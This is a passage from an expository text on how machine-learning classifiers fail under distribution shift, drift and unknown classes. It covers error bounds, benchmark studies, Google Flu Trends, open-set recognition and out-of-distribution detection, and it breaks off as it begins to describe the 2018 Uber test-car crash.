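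Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a practical way to bound a classifier's error on new cases without labels for them. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on cases like those used in training (source cases) and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones (target cases). Suppose the original has a 5% error rate on source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source cases and 20% of target cases. The bound on target error is then 5% + 20% − 3% = 22%, plus a sampling margin of about 2.7 points for 10,000 source and 10,000 target cases. The bound holds if the original's error rate rises from source to target by no more than its rate of disagreement with the critic does.

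In experiments on a range of image benchmarks, this bound was valid almost every time, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The condition is plausible because the critic is chosen to approximate the worst case, and the true labels are not. The two-worlds argument still applies, however, because the critic is chosen only from simple functions of what the network has already learned to detect. If the correct labels depend on something the network never learned to detect, the bound can fail. Rosenfeld and Garg accept this, writing that bounding error under distribution shift without assumptions is "fundamentally impossible".

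### Testing models outside their training distribution

Even an unintended shift in the data can substantially reduce accuracy. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for widely used models. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% on the old test to 72.2% on the new one.

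Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest images they had collected, the models regained almost exactly their original accuracy. Chance can't explain the drop, because the random error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. Years of tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation, because later models, which had benefited from more tuning, lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A small difference in how people selected the photographs apparently lowered the models' accuracy by more than ten points. Some of that loss may be irreducible, since harder photographs can also be more ambiguous.

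The models' results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

If this line continued, a model with a perfect score on the old test would still be wrong on about 9% of the new images. This is only an extrapolation, because no model in 2019 was nearly good enough to check it. But it suggests that we might learn little from even a perfect score on one test about how a model would do on another that people tried to make identical.

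*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with larger shifts of the kind that occur in practice. In one, a classifier learns to recognize 182 animal species in photographs from over 200 camera traps, which are automatic outdoor cameras. The test photographs come from other cameras, where the backgrounds, lighting and local animals differ. Another dataset uses small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, with separate hospitals for training and testing. Hospitals stain and photograph slides differently, so the same tissue can differ in colour. In a third, models identify the type of building or land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Each model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data than on new data resembling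 their training data.

Models already in use, like those tested on benchmarks, can perform worse on new data. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested an early version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. Some of that gap may come from differences between the patients, and some from differences in how sepsis was labeled, because there are several ways to define it and date its onset.

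### How far large pretrained models have closed the gap

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge and varied collection of data. That variety makes new cases more likely to overlap with the training data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models for medical tissue images with older networks, testing them under eleven realistic disturbances and on data chosen to be unlike the training data. The foundation models did consistently better on both tests. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, however, and mid-sized models were at least as resilient as larger ones.

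The features that pathology foundation models compute still strongly reflect differences between hospitals. Sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show the same kinds of tissue looking noticeably more purple when they come from one medical centre than from another. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reviews an evaluation of ten foundation models. For nine of them, a classifier could use the model's features to identify the hospital an image came from with 93% to 99% accuracy. Tissue misclassifications often occurred because the models had matched an image with others from the same hospital.

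Another evaluation reviewed in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* scored 20 models with a robustness index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the index measures how far biology, rather than the hospital an image came from, determines which images a model treats as similar. The comparison covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Combining colour correction of the images with adjustments to the models' features didn't eliminate the drops in performance between hospitals.

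More recent work has reduced the hospitals' influence further. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), additional training raised the robustness index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores tended towards about 0.9. The models' ability to tell tissue classes apart changed comparatively little. Because the index isn't an error rate, a model that scores 0.9 could still make too many mistakes at a particular hospital, and only labelled slides from that hospital would show how many.

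Progress on wildlife photographs is harder to judge. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, can classify animals without special training. On one collection of camera-trap photographs, *WildIng* (2026) reports that CLIP correctly classified 39.1% of images from one set of locations and 34.7% from another. The gap is less than 5 points, but CLIP was wrong about most images from both. The paper's own method was more accurate in both places, at 50.1% and 40.0%, although the gap grew to about 10 points. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of reliability unless accuracy is also high.

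*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that CLIP does poorly on two WILDS datasets, one of camera-trap images and one of satellite images, without further training and improves substantially with it. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) also reports notably low accuracy on WILDS before adaptation, and better results after adapting the model with a few examples from the new setting. At least for CLIP, broad pretraining doesn't remove the need for data from the setting where the model is used.

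High scores on older benchmarks may also come from overlap between training and test data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that when models are trained on much of the web, their training data probably already includes most of the supposedly new settings in these tests, such as sketches or paintings of familiar objects. *LAION-C* (2025) adds that many of the tests were designed to differ from ImageNet, which the leading models no longer train on. The overlap still benefits users whose own cases resemble something on the web, but a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will handle a rare disease or a new type of scanner.

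### What the impossibility theorems leave open

The results from the tissue models also show that a worst-case bound can be far above the actual error. Suppose a classifier can tell two hospitals' images apart with 93% accuracy. If two rules in the set disagree on exactly the images that this classifier assigns to one of the hospitals, *D* is at least 0.86. The Ben-David bound would then allow a target error of 86% or more, even for a model that works equally well in both hospitals. Differences in colour make the hospitals easy to tell apart, but they cause errors only if the model relies on colour to recognize disease.

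The impossibility theorems show that for every learning method there is a possible world in which it fails, and that source data and unlabelled target data can't rule that world out. They don't show that this world is likely. If disease looks the same in children as in adults, a program trained only on adults may read every child's scan correctly. A shift can even reduce errors. At a clinic where every patient's blood value is below −1 or above 3, and each value means what it did before, the old cut-off at 1 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

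A claim that a system will be error-free in a new setting can be true, and sometimes there are good reasons to believe it. But those reasons always include an assumption about how the new setting relates to the old one. An assumption that was correct when a hospital installed the program may later become false.

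## Can retraining keep up with a changing world?

When cases change, developers can retrain the model on newer ones. If the world changes once and then settles, enough new labels will restore the lost accuracy. Drift, distribution shift that continues over time, is harder because the new labels go out of date too.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a clinic retrains its classifier after every patient, using the latest *r* patients with known diagnoses. If *r* is small, the training sample is noisy. If *r* is large, the sample includes patients from a time when the same readings meant something different. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe this trade-off with a bound. Let Δ be the most that any rule's error rate can change from one patient to the next, and let ν be the VC dimension of the set of rules. The classifier's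 error rate then exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most about

√(ν/*r*) + *r*Δ.

The formula ignores constant factors, so its numbers are only illustrative. With a ν of 10 and a Δ of one in a million, it gives these values:

| Latest examples used | Sampling error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 13,600 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

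Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, *r* = (ν/4Δ²)^(1/3), or about 13,600 patients. A clinic with ten million records would therefore do best to train on only a small, recent fraction of them. The total at this window is about 1.9 × (νΔ)^(1/3), so halving it requires drift that is eight times slower. Every extra example helps when the distribution is fixed, but under drift there is a best number of recent examples to use, as Mazzetto (2024) explains in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*.

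The floor is lower if the labels contain no noise and some rule in the set is exactly right at each moment. Sampling error then falls roughly as ν/*r*, the best window shrinks to about 3,200 patients, and the total is 2√(νΔ), or 0.6%. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, report that this square-root rate is optimal for noise-free labels and the cube-root rate is optimal for labels with arbitrary noise. They prove that a learner can also get close to the square-root rate if each label is flipped independently with a probability safely below one half. But they also give evidence, based on an unproven conjecture, that any algorithm fast enough to be practical can do no better than the cube-root rate even under this milder noise.

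### A limit on every algorithm

Better weighting of old data can't entirely remove the floor on the error rate. Helmbold and Long (1994) explain why with an example in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*. Ten dusty roads of equal length each have a slow truck that is equally likely to be spraying water or empty. Between observations, the trucks together cover one millionth of the total length. At each step, the learner predicts whether a random point is wet and is then told the answer. Points ahead of the trucks are always dry. The first observed point behind each truck shows whether that truck is spraying, but the learner has only a 50% chance of predicting that point correctly.

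After about 3,200 steps, the trucks have covered 0.3% of the total length. For any truck, there is still a 61% chance that no earlier point fell behind it. So about 0.2% of predictions at that step are coin tosses, and the learner's error rate is about 0.1%.

Helmbold and Long proved a limit for classifiers that compare a weighted sum of *n* inputs with a cut-off. If the correct rule can change its answer on a share Δ of cases at each step, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below √(*n*Δ)/e² at every moment, even with unlimited computing power. For ten inputs and a Δ of one in a million, this limit is about 0.04%. The theorem assumes noise-free labels, so at every moment some rule makes no mistakes. The learner still makes errors because it can't identify that rule quickly enough.

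### When drift does less damage

These limits assume that the drift is the worst Δ allows and that it never stops. Real change may be much less harmful. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the labels in two small regions keep flipping back and forth. The distribution changes by Δ at every step, but no past distribution is further than Δ from the current one, so even very old data remain almost correct. With enough data, the excess error can fall to about Δ.

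Change may also be rare. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni (2000), in *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, prove bounds for several restricted kinds of change, including infrequent but arbitrary breaks. Suppose the correct rule changes completely once every million cases, the same average pace as before, and a learner notices each break at once. If it guesses at random for the next 10,000 cases and then trains on everything since the break, the formula without its drift term gives an average excess error of about 1%, compared with 4% under steady drift.

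If change slows down, mistakes can become increasingly rare. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) prove that, with noise-free labels, the share of wrong predictions can fall towards zero if the total drift grows more slowly than the number of predictions. For example, if the drift at step *t* is 1/*t*, the total after a million steps is only about 14. The number of mistakes may still grow without limit, even as their share falls towards zero. For straight-line classifiers, they show that this condition on drift is also necessary. If the line may keep turning at a steady pace, each turn leaves a small set of cases whose labels the learner can only guess.

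Change that follows a pattern may cause no lasting loss of accuracy. Suppose the clinic's laboratory alternates each week between its old chemical and the one that adds 1 to every reading. A classifier that ignores the date has to use a compromise cut-off of 1.5, which misclassifies 18.8% of patients. One that uses the date can learn both cut-offs and return to 15.9%, the Bayes error for either chemical. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner that takes time as an input can approach the Bayes error under certain assumptions about how the data change, and that standard training can fail on the same data.

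Such patterns are hard to exploit in practice. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) notes that existing methods often fail to anticipate even simple, predictable changes. In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), Madaan, Chopra and Cho tested whether past versions of a model could be used to build a better one for the future. Some of their methods averaged the parameters of past versions, and another extended the latest change in the parameters. Across tasks that included news summaries, satellite images and yearbook photographs, no method consistently beat the latest model. Sometimes reversing part of the latest change worked better than extending it. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the changes follow a process that the learner can work out from past data.

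### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires Δ, which developers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a suitable window without it, by checking whether older data still agree with newer data. It starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it compares every rule's error rate on the current window of *r* examples with that rule's error rate on the latest 2*r*. If chance could explain the largest difference, it doubles the window and repeats the comparison; otherwise it stops and uses the latest *r* examples.

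Suppose the laboratory switched permanently to the new chemical 10,000 patients ago. The old cut-off of 1 would be wrong for about 26% of the latest 10,000 patients but only 21% of the latest 20,000, because it still fits the older half. A large enough difference between the two error rates shows that the older data come from a different distribution. The algorithm allows a generous margin for chance, so it can miss small changes. Even so, Mazzetto and Upfal prove that its error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window.

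If nothing has changed, the algorithm uses at least half of the data, and the error keeps falling as data accumulate. A developer who fixed the window in advance, based on a pessimistic guess about Δ, would lose this benefit. But Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for any algorithm, including this one, some sequence of distributions within the allowed drift stops its excess error from falling much below the floor. For many useful sets of rules, comparing every rule is also computationally hard, so the algorithm has to rely on approximations.

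### How much models age

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) measured what happens without retraining on new cases. In one task, networks had to tell male from female students in 37,921 American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The researchers chose many different cutoff years, and for each one they trained networks on all the photographs up to that year and tested them on later ones. The most accurate networks got about 92.8% right on unseen photographs from the last period in their training data, but 79.0% on average in later periods. They had learned to rely on small details, and hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed over the decades.

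The simplest network's accuracy fell only about 7 points, from 69.3% to 62.3%, but it was still much less accurate on average than the others. The more accurate networks lost their lead only on the most distant years, when every network was close to guessing. A developer choosing a model therefore needs to know how long it will run between updates, because the model that loses accuracy most slowly may be the least accurate for the next few years.

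Performance doesn't decline this much on every task. Holzinger and Colletti also had networks assign scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 to subject categories. They scored each network by how often it ranked a paper that belonged to a category above one that didn't. Most scores started at 97% to 98% and fell by about 3 points on later papers. All these networks used word representations from a language model that had already learned much of the vocabulary, which probably helped.

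Madaan and colleagues compared a news summarization model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 30% higher than the updated model's.

### Late labels and sudden breaks

Retraining requires correct answers, which can take a long time to arrive. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) study models that predict whether a psychiatric patient will attempt suicide within a year. An attempt may appear in the records after a week, but a hospital has to wait the full year to know that a patient made none. A model trained today on complete outcomes therefore learns from patients seen at least a year ago.

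If *k* patients arrive before a label becomes available, the drift term grows from *r*Δ to (*r* + *k*)Δ. With 100,000 patients a year and a Δ of one in a million, a one-year delay adds 10 percentage points to the 4% floor. Retraining more often doesn't help, because the labels don't exist yet. Methods that widen their range of possible answers after a run of errors also need labels to detect those errors.

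After a sudden change, there are at first no labelled cases from the new situation, so every retrained model still reflects the old one. American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes in 2015, for example, and the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed both who sought care and what put people at risk. Hospitals could prepare for the new codes by translating old codes into them, but they couldn't do the same for the pandemic. Xiong and colleagues add that frequent retraining is often impractical in medicine anyway, because of regulation and the cost of expert labels and computing.

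They propose training for several possible futures instead. Their method fits a separate model to each past period, mixes these with the current model, and keeps the mixtures that still predict current cases reasonably well. It then chooses the predictor whose worst performance across these possible futures is best. On hospital records from 2005 to 2021, its predictions were more stable across the coding change and the pandemic than those of competing methods. But the method assumes the future will resemble some mixture of past periods, so it can't guarantee good predictions if something entirely new happens.

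### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of a model that failed to keep up is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of a week or two. Google tried to estimate the current share from how many people searched for certain terms. Its engineers had compared 50 million terms with several years of CDC figures and kept 45. Some terms, such as those about high school basketball, matched only because they were also popular in winter, and the engineers had to remove them.

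Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring rather than winter. Google revised the system that year, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in "The Parable of Google Flu" (*Science*, 2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They pointed out that Google had changed its search engine during this period, for example by suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses. News about flu, including Google's own estimates, may also have prompted healthy people to search. The same number of searches then no longer indicated the same amount of illness, a change known as concept shift.

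Lazer and colleagues found that a simple model using only CDC figures at least two weeks old had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The searches therefore still contained useful information, but Google's model no longer used it correctly. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. That year, Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and S. C. Kou described a model called ARGO, which combined searches with recent CDC figures and was retrained every week on the previous two years of data. It was more accurate than both Google's system and simply repeating the latest CDC figure.

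### Is there anything stable to learn?

Some critics think faster retraining would not solve the problem. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a trained model is reliable only for cases from the distribution that produced its training data. Minds, languages and societies are complex systems, which keep producing new elements and interactions. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that even a very long record may not show how often each state will occur in future. They conclude that no sample of these systems' behaviour, however large, is representative, and that machines can't model them adequately. They accept that machine learning is useful for narrower tasks with more regular data.

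Prediction can still be possible without a stable distribution. Imagine a counter that starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 each day, depending on a coin toss. Its values spread out over time, so they have no stable distribution. But the daily changes do have one, and the prediction that tomorrow's value will differ from today's by exactly 1 is never wrong. Similarly, the drift bounds allow the distribution to change, as long as it changes slowly enough. Scientific writing comes from the kind of system Landgrebe and Smith describe, yet the networks that sorted papers by subject lost little accuracy over the years.

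Landgrebe and Smith could answer that nobody can guarantee a complex system will change slowly. That is right, and a good reason to reject any promise that a model of human behaviour will stay error-free forever. But it doesn't show that such a model must be inaccurate today or next month. The model's accuracy over those periods depends on how fast the relevant patterns change, which researchers can measure for each task, at least for the past.

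In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. He calls this the "stable-world principle." He thinks simple rules often do better under uncertainty. With Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and other colleagues, he tested a rule that predicts doctor visits for flu by repeating the most recent figure. Over the years Google Flu Trends ran, the rule's average error was roughly half that of Google's system.

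The drift formula supports part of this claim. Raising ν from 10 to 10,000 raises the floor from 4% to 41%, because a richer set of rules needs more examples and therefore older ones. But the floor measures only how much error exceeds that of the best rule in the set, and a richer set may contain a much better rule. ARGO had many more parameters than the rule of repeating the latest figure, but it predicted flu better because it used that figure as an input and retrained every week.

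Gigerenzer's principle also depends on what has to be stable. Although the weather changes every day, the physics behind it stays the same, so a complex model such as GraphCast can learn from decades of old data. Google's engineers had no comparably stable law connecting searches with illness, and a change to the search page was enough to make their old data misleading.

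## What does a classifier do with things outside all its classes?

Retraining can help a classifier choose correctly among its labels, but it can't help when none of them is right. Suppose a program labels every chest scan as healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis. If a patient has lung cancer, any label the program gives the scan will be wrong.

If a share *u* of patients have something outside the list, and the program is wrong about a share *e* of the others, then

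error rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*e*.

If *u* is 2%, a program that never confuses its three classes still has an error rate of 2%. This is approximation error, which the developers caused by choosing a list of classes without the right answer. It need not be Bayes error, because the scan may show the cancer clearly.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call a task closed-set if developers know every class in advance, and open-set if unknown classes can turn up in use. They measure how open a task is by

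openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (classes met in use + classes to recognize)).

A program that learns ten animal species and is given photographs of only those ten has an openness of 0%. If it is given photographs of 70 species, including the original ten, the openness is 50%. Openness depends only on the number of classes. The 60 extra species could make up half of all photographs or one in a million, so openness doesn't give an error rate.

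Developers can add a class called "other" and train it on examples of everything else, which works for things that resemble those examples. Scheirer and colleagues point out that developers can usually collect good examples of the class they care about, but the things outside it are too varied to sample well. A program whose "other" class was trained on tumours and broken ribs might still label a swallowed coin as tuberculosis.

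### Why the wrong answer can come with high confidence

One might hope that the program would at least be unsure about the cancer patient. But most classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of class *k* = e^(score of *k*) / (sum of e^(score) over all the classes).

These probabilities always add up to 100% over the known classes. Scores of 5 for pneumonia, 1 for tuberculosis and 0 for healthy give pneumonia a probability of 97.6%. Scores of −10, −14 and −15 give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. A scan that fits all three classes badly can therefore get a high probability for one of them if it fits that one slightly less badly. The 97.6% is the probability of pneumonia assuming the patient is healthy or has one of the two listed diseases, and the program has no output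 for cases where that assumption is false.

The way models extrapolate makes this worse. In the blood clinic from earlier sections, the probability of disease at a reading of *x* is 1/(1 + e^(2 − 2*x*)). A reading of 11 is nine standard deviations above the diseased average of 2, so it probably comes from a faulty machine or a third condition. Yet the formula gives a two-in-a-billion chance that the patient is healthy.

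Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a very common type of neural network can also be almost certain about inputs far from its training data. These networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top score and the others normally grows in proportion to the distance, so the top probability approaches 100%.

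The theorem holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's parameters. It doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Even so, networks have given confident labels to images unlike anything in their training data.

Other designs avoid the problem. If a network bases its scores on how close an input is to the training examples, all the scores fade with distance and the probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to be unsure about images of random noise. This substantially lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while their error rate on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that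 dominates all the others far from the data. But these guarantees apply only to inputs far from the training data, so they don't cover a tumour that looks much like pneumonia.

### How often will something new turn up?

A hospital can estimate how often it will see a diagnosis that isn't in its records. Suppose it has records of 10,000 cases, and 120 diagnoses occur exactly once. Then for exactly 120 of the 10,000 cases, the diagnosis appears in none of the other 9,999. So if the next patient comes from the same distribution, the chance that the diagnosis will be new to the hospital is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

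This is the Good–Turing estimate, which, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the reason it works. A diagnosis with probability *p* occurs exactly once among *n* cases with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* and adding up over all diagnoses gives the average value of the estimate,

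Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),

which is also exactly the average chance that a case is new after *n* − 1 others.

If the developers give every recorded diagnosis its own class, the program will therefore be wrong about at least about 1.2% of new patients. In practice, the developers might leave out the 120 diagnoses with a single case, because one scan is too little to learn a disease from. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) also sets out a version of the same estimate that puts the combined probability of those diagnoses at twice the number of diagnoses seen exactly twice, divided by *n*. If 50 diagnoses occur twice, that is 1%, and the share of patients whose diagnosis has no class rises to about 2.2%.

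More records reduce the chance that the next one is of a new kind, but slowly if there are many rare kinds. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, describe distributions in which the *j*th most common kind has a probability roughly proportional to *j*^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1. The closer α is to 1, the more of the total probability belongs to rare kinds. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* explains that, for these distributions, the number of kinds seen exactly once grows in proportion to *n*^α, where *n* is the number of records. Dividing that number by *n* gives the chance that the next record is of a new kind, which falls only as *n*^(α − 1).

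| α | Data needed to halve the chance of a new kind | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

With an α of 0.8, the hospital would need a billion cases to bring the chance down from 1.2% to 0.12%.

The estimate is unreliable for small samples. In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers name six countries, three of them only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%. If only two countries had been named once, the estimate would have been 13%, and if four had, it would have been 27%.

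Even with plenty of data, the chance that the next case has a new diagnosis is hard to estimate when that chance is very small. If no diagnosis occurs exactly once in the data, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but the true chance may not be. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can estimate the chance to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution, however many cases it has. They construct pairs of distributions that can easily produce the same sample, although something new is 40% more likely under one than under the other. Ayed and colleagues show that the estimate's relative error does shrink as data accumulate if rare kinds follow the pattern in the table. The chance of a new diagnosis is therefore easier to estimate when new diagnoses are common than when someone wants to show that they almost never occur. Estimates based on past cases also don't account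 for diseases that don't exist yet.

### Leaving some of the space unlabelled

A classifier can't have a class for everything. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs. A standard method draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the rest, and labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far it is from the training examples. If a raccoon falls on that side, the program labels it "dog" too. The program could instead label only inputs near its training examples.

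They call the region far from any training data open space, and define the open-space risk of a rule as

volume of open space labelled "dog" / total volume labelled "dog".

Suppose readings in the blood clinic can go up to 101, and the diseased patients in the training data have values up to 5. A rule that flags everything above 1 covers a range of length 100, of which 96 is open space, so its open-space risk is 96%. A rule that flags only values between 1 and 6 has a risk of 20%, because 1 of the 5 units it covers is open space.

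A program that accepts only exact copies of its training examples has almost no open-space risk, but it is useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of open-space risk and a multiple of the training error. Their method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so only the slab between them counts as "dog". The slab still extends without limit in the other directions.

Open-space risk measures volume, whereas an error rate depends on where cases occur. A classifier with a tiny open-space risk will still mistake a raccoon for a dog if the raccoon looks enough like one to fall inside the slab. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possible definition, and note that including the probabilities of unknown classes would require more assumptions.

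### When can a program learn to detect the unknown?

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the training distribution produces. A detector scores each input and rejects those that score too low. The score may be the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, or a measure of how close the input is to the training examples. Developers usually have to build the detector from known inputs alone.

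In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can detect inputs from outside the known classes well in general. They call detection learnable if some method comes close to the best available detector once it has enough known examples, whatever the unknown inputs are like and however common they are. Detection is not learnable if known and unknown inputs can overlap. For example, if known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unknown ones from 1 to 3, an input between 1 and 2 could be either.

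| Share of unknown inputs | Error if the detector accepts values from 1 to 2 | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain only known inputs, so they are the same in both rows and can't show which row applies, however many examples there are. A detector that tosses a coin for each value in the overlap has an error rate of 25% either way, 20 percentage points above the best possible. Even a developer who knew the share of unknown inputs couldn't get the error rate below 5% for these inputs.

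Detecting unknown inputs can remain unlearnable even when they never overlap with known ones. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that a classifier can learn. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet that condition, but the number of possible images has millions of digits, and the guarantee could require about as many examples as there are possible images. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere and should design different ones for different situations.

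Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this standard is too strict because it requires one number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every possible distribution. When they let the number depend on the distribution, several negative results become positive.

The clearest case is when every unknown input is more than some fixed distance, say 0.1, from every known one. The detector accepts whatever lies within 0.1 of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as training examples are added. If known inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, 100 examples are enough to bring wrong rejections down to 0.6% or less on average. If they spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the same guarantee takes about 50,000. Any given range has a sufficient number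 of examples, though no single number is enough for all ranges. Developers who know a limit on the range can therefore fix the number in advance.

This seems closer to what a developer needs, but it still depends on an assumption about inputs nobody has seen. The developer must know the minimum distance, or something similar about how smoothly the inputs are distributed. Garov and Chaudhuri show that without such a condition, the lack of overlap isn't enough even under their more generous standard. If 10% of inputs are unknown, every method has an expected error of at least 9%, or arbitrarily close to it, for some pair of distributions, while accepting everything gives an error of 10%. Their positive results also don't apply when known and unknown inputs overlap, and such overlap always rules out perfect detection.

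### Detection with vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP measure how well an image matches any piece of text, so a detector built on one can compare an image with words outside the list of classes. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), Xue Jiang and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and thousands of other words chosen to be far from those names in meaning. Their detector rejected images that matched the other words too well.

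When the threshold was set so that the detector accepted 95% of ImageNet images, it wrongly accepted about 2% of images from a collection of plants, 44% of images of textures, and an average of 25% across four collections. Suppose a company uses such a detector on 10,000 images, of which 100 belong to no known class. At that average rate, it would catch 75 of the 100 and also reject 495 ordinary images. Wrong labels on unknown images would fall from 100 to 25, but the total number of errors would rise to 520 if each needless rejection counts as one.

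Similarity makes detection much harder, as the theorems suggest. Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang's *AdaNeg* (2024) improves the method by adapting it to the images it receives in use. Given one image from a known class and one clearly different unknown image, its score ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. This fell to about 77% when the unknown image resembled the known classes. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well do better, but one with a higher average could still perform poorly on the similar images.

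An open vocabulary also lets users change the list, so a hospital could add "lung cancer" without retraining the model. But softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the entries on any given list, so the model will again label the raccoon a dog if the user offers only dogs, birds and frogs. A model that writes its answer freely can name anything it has words for or answer "I don't know", so the share of unlisted cases no longer sets a minimum error rate.

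A model may fail to recognize something even when it has a word for it. In the earlier wildlife test, CLIP misidentified most photographs even though the right species was among its options. Other things have no name yet. In December 2019, no model could have labelled a scan "COVID-19". The best available answer would have been a description, such as "pneumonia of unknown cause".

### The Uber test car

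On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".

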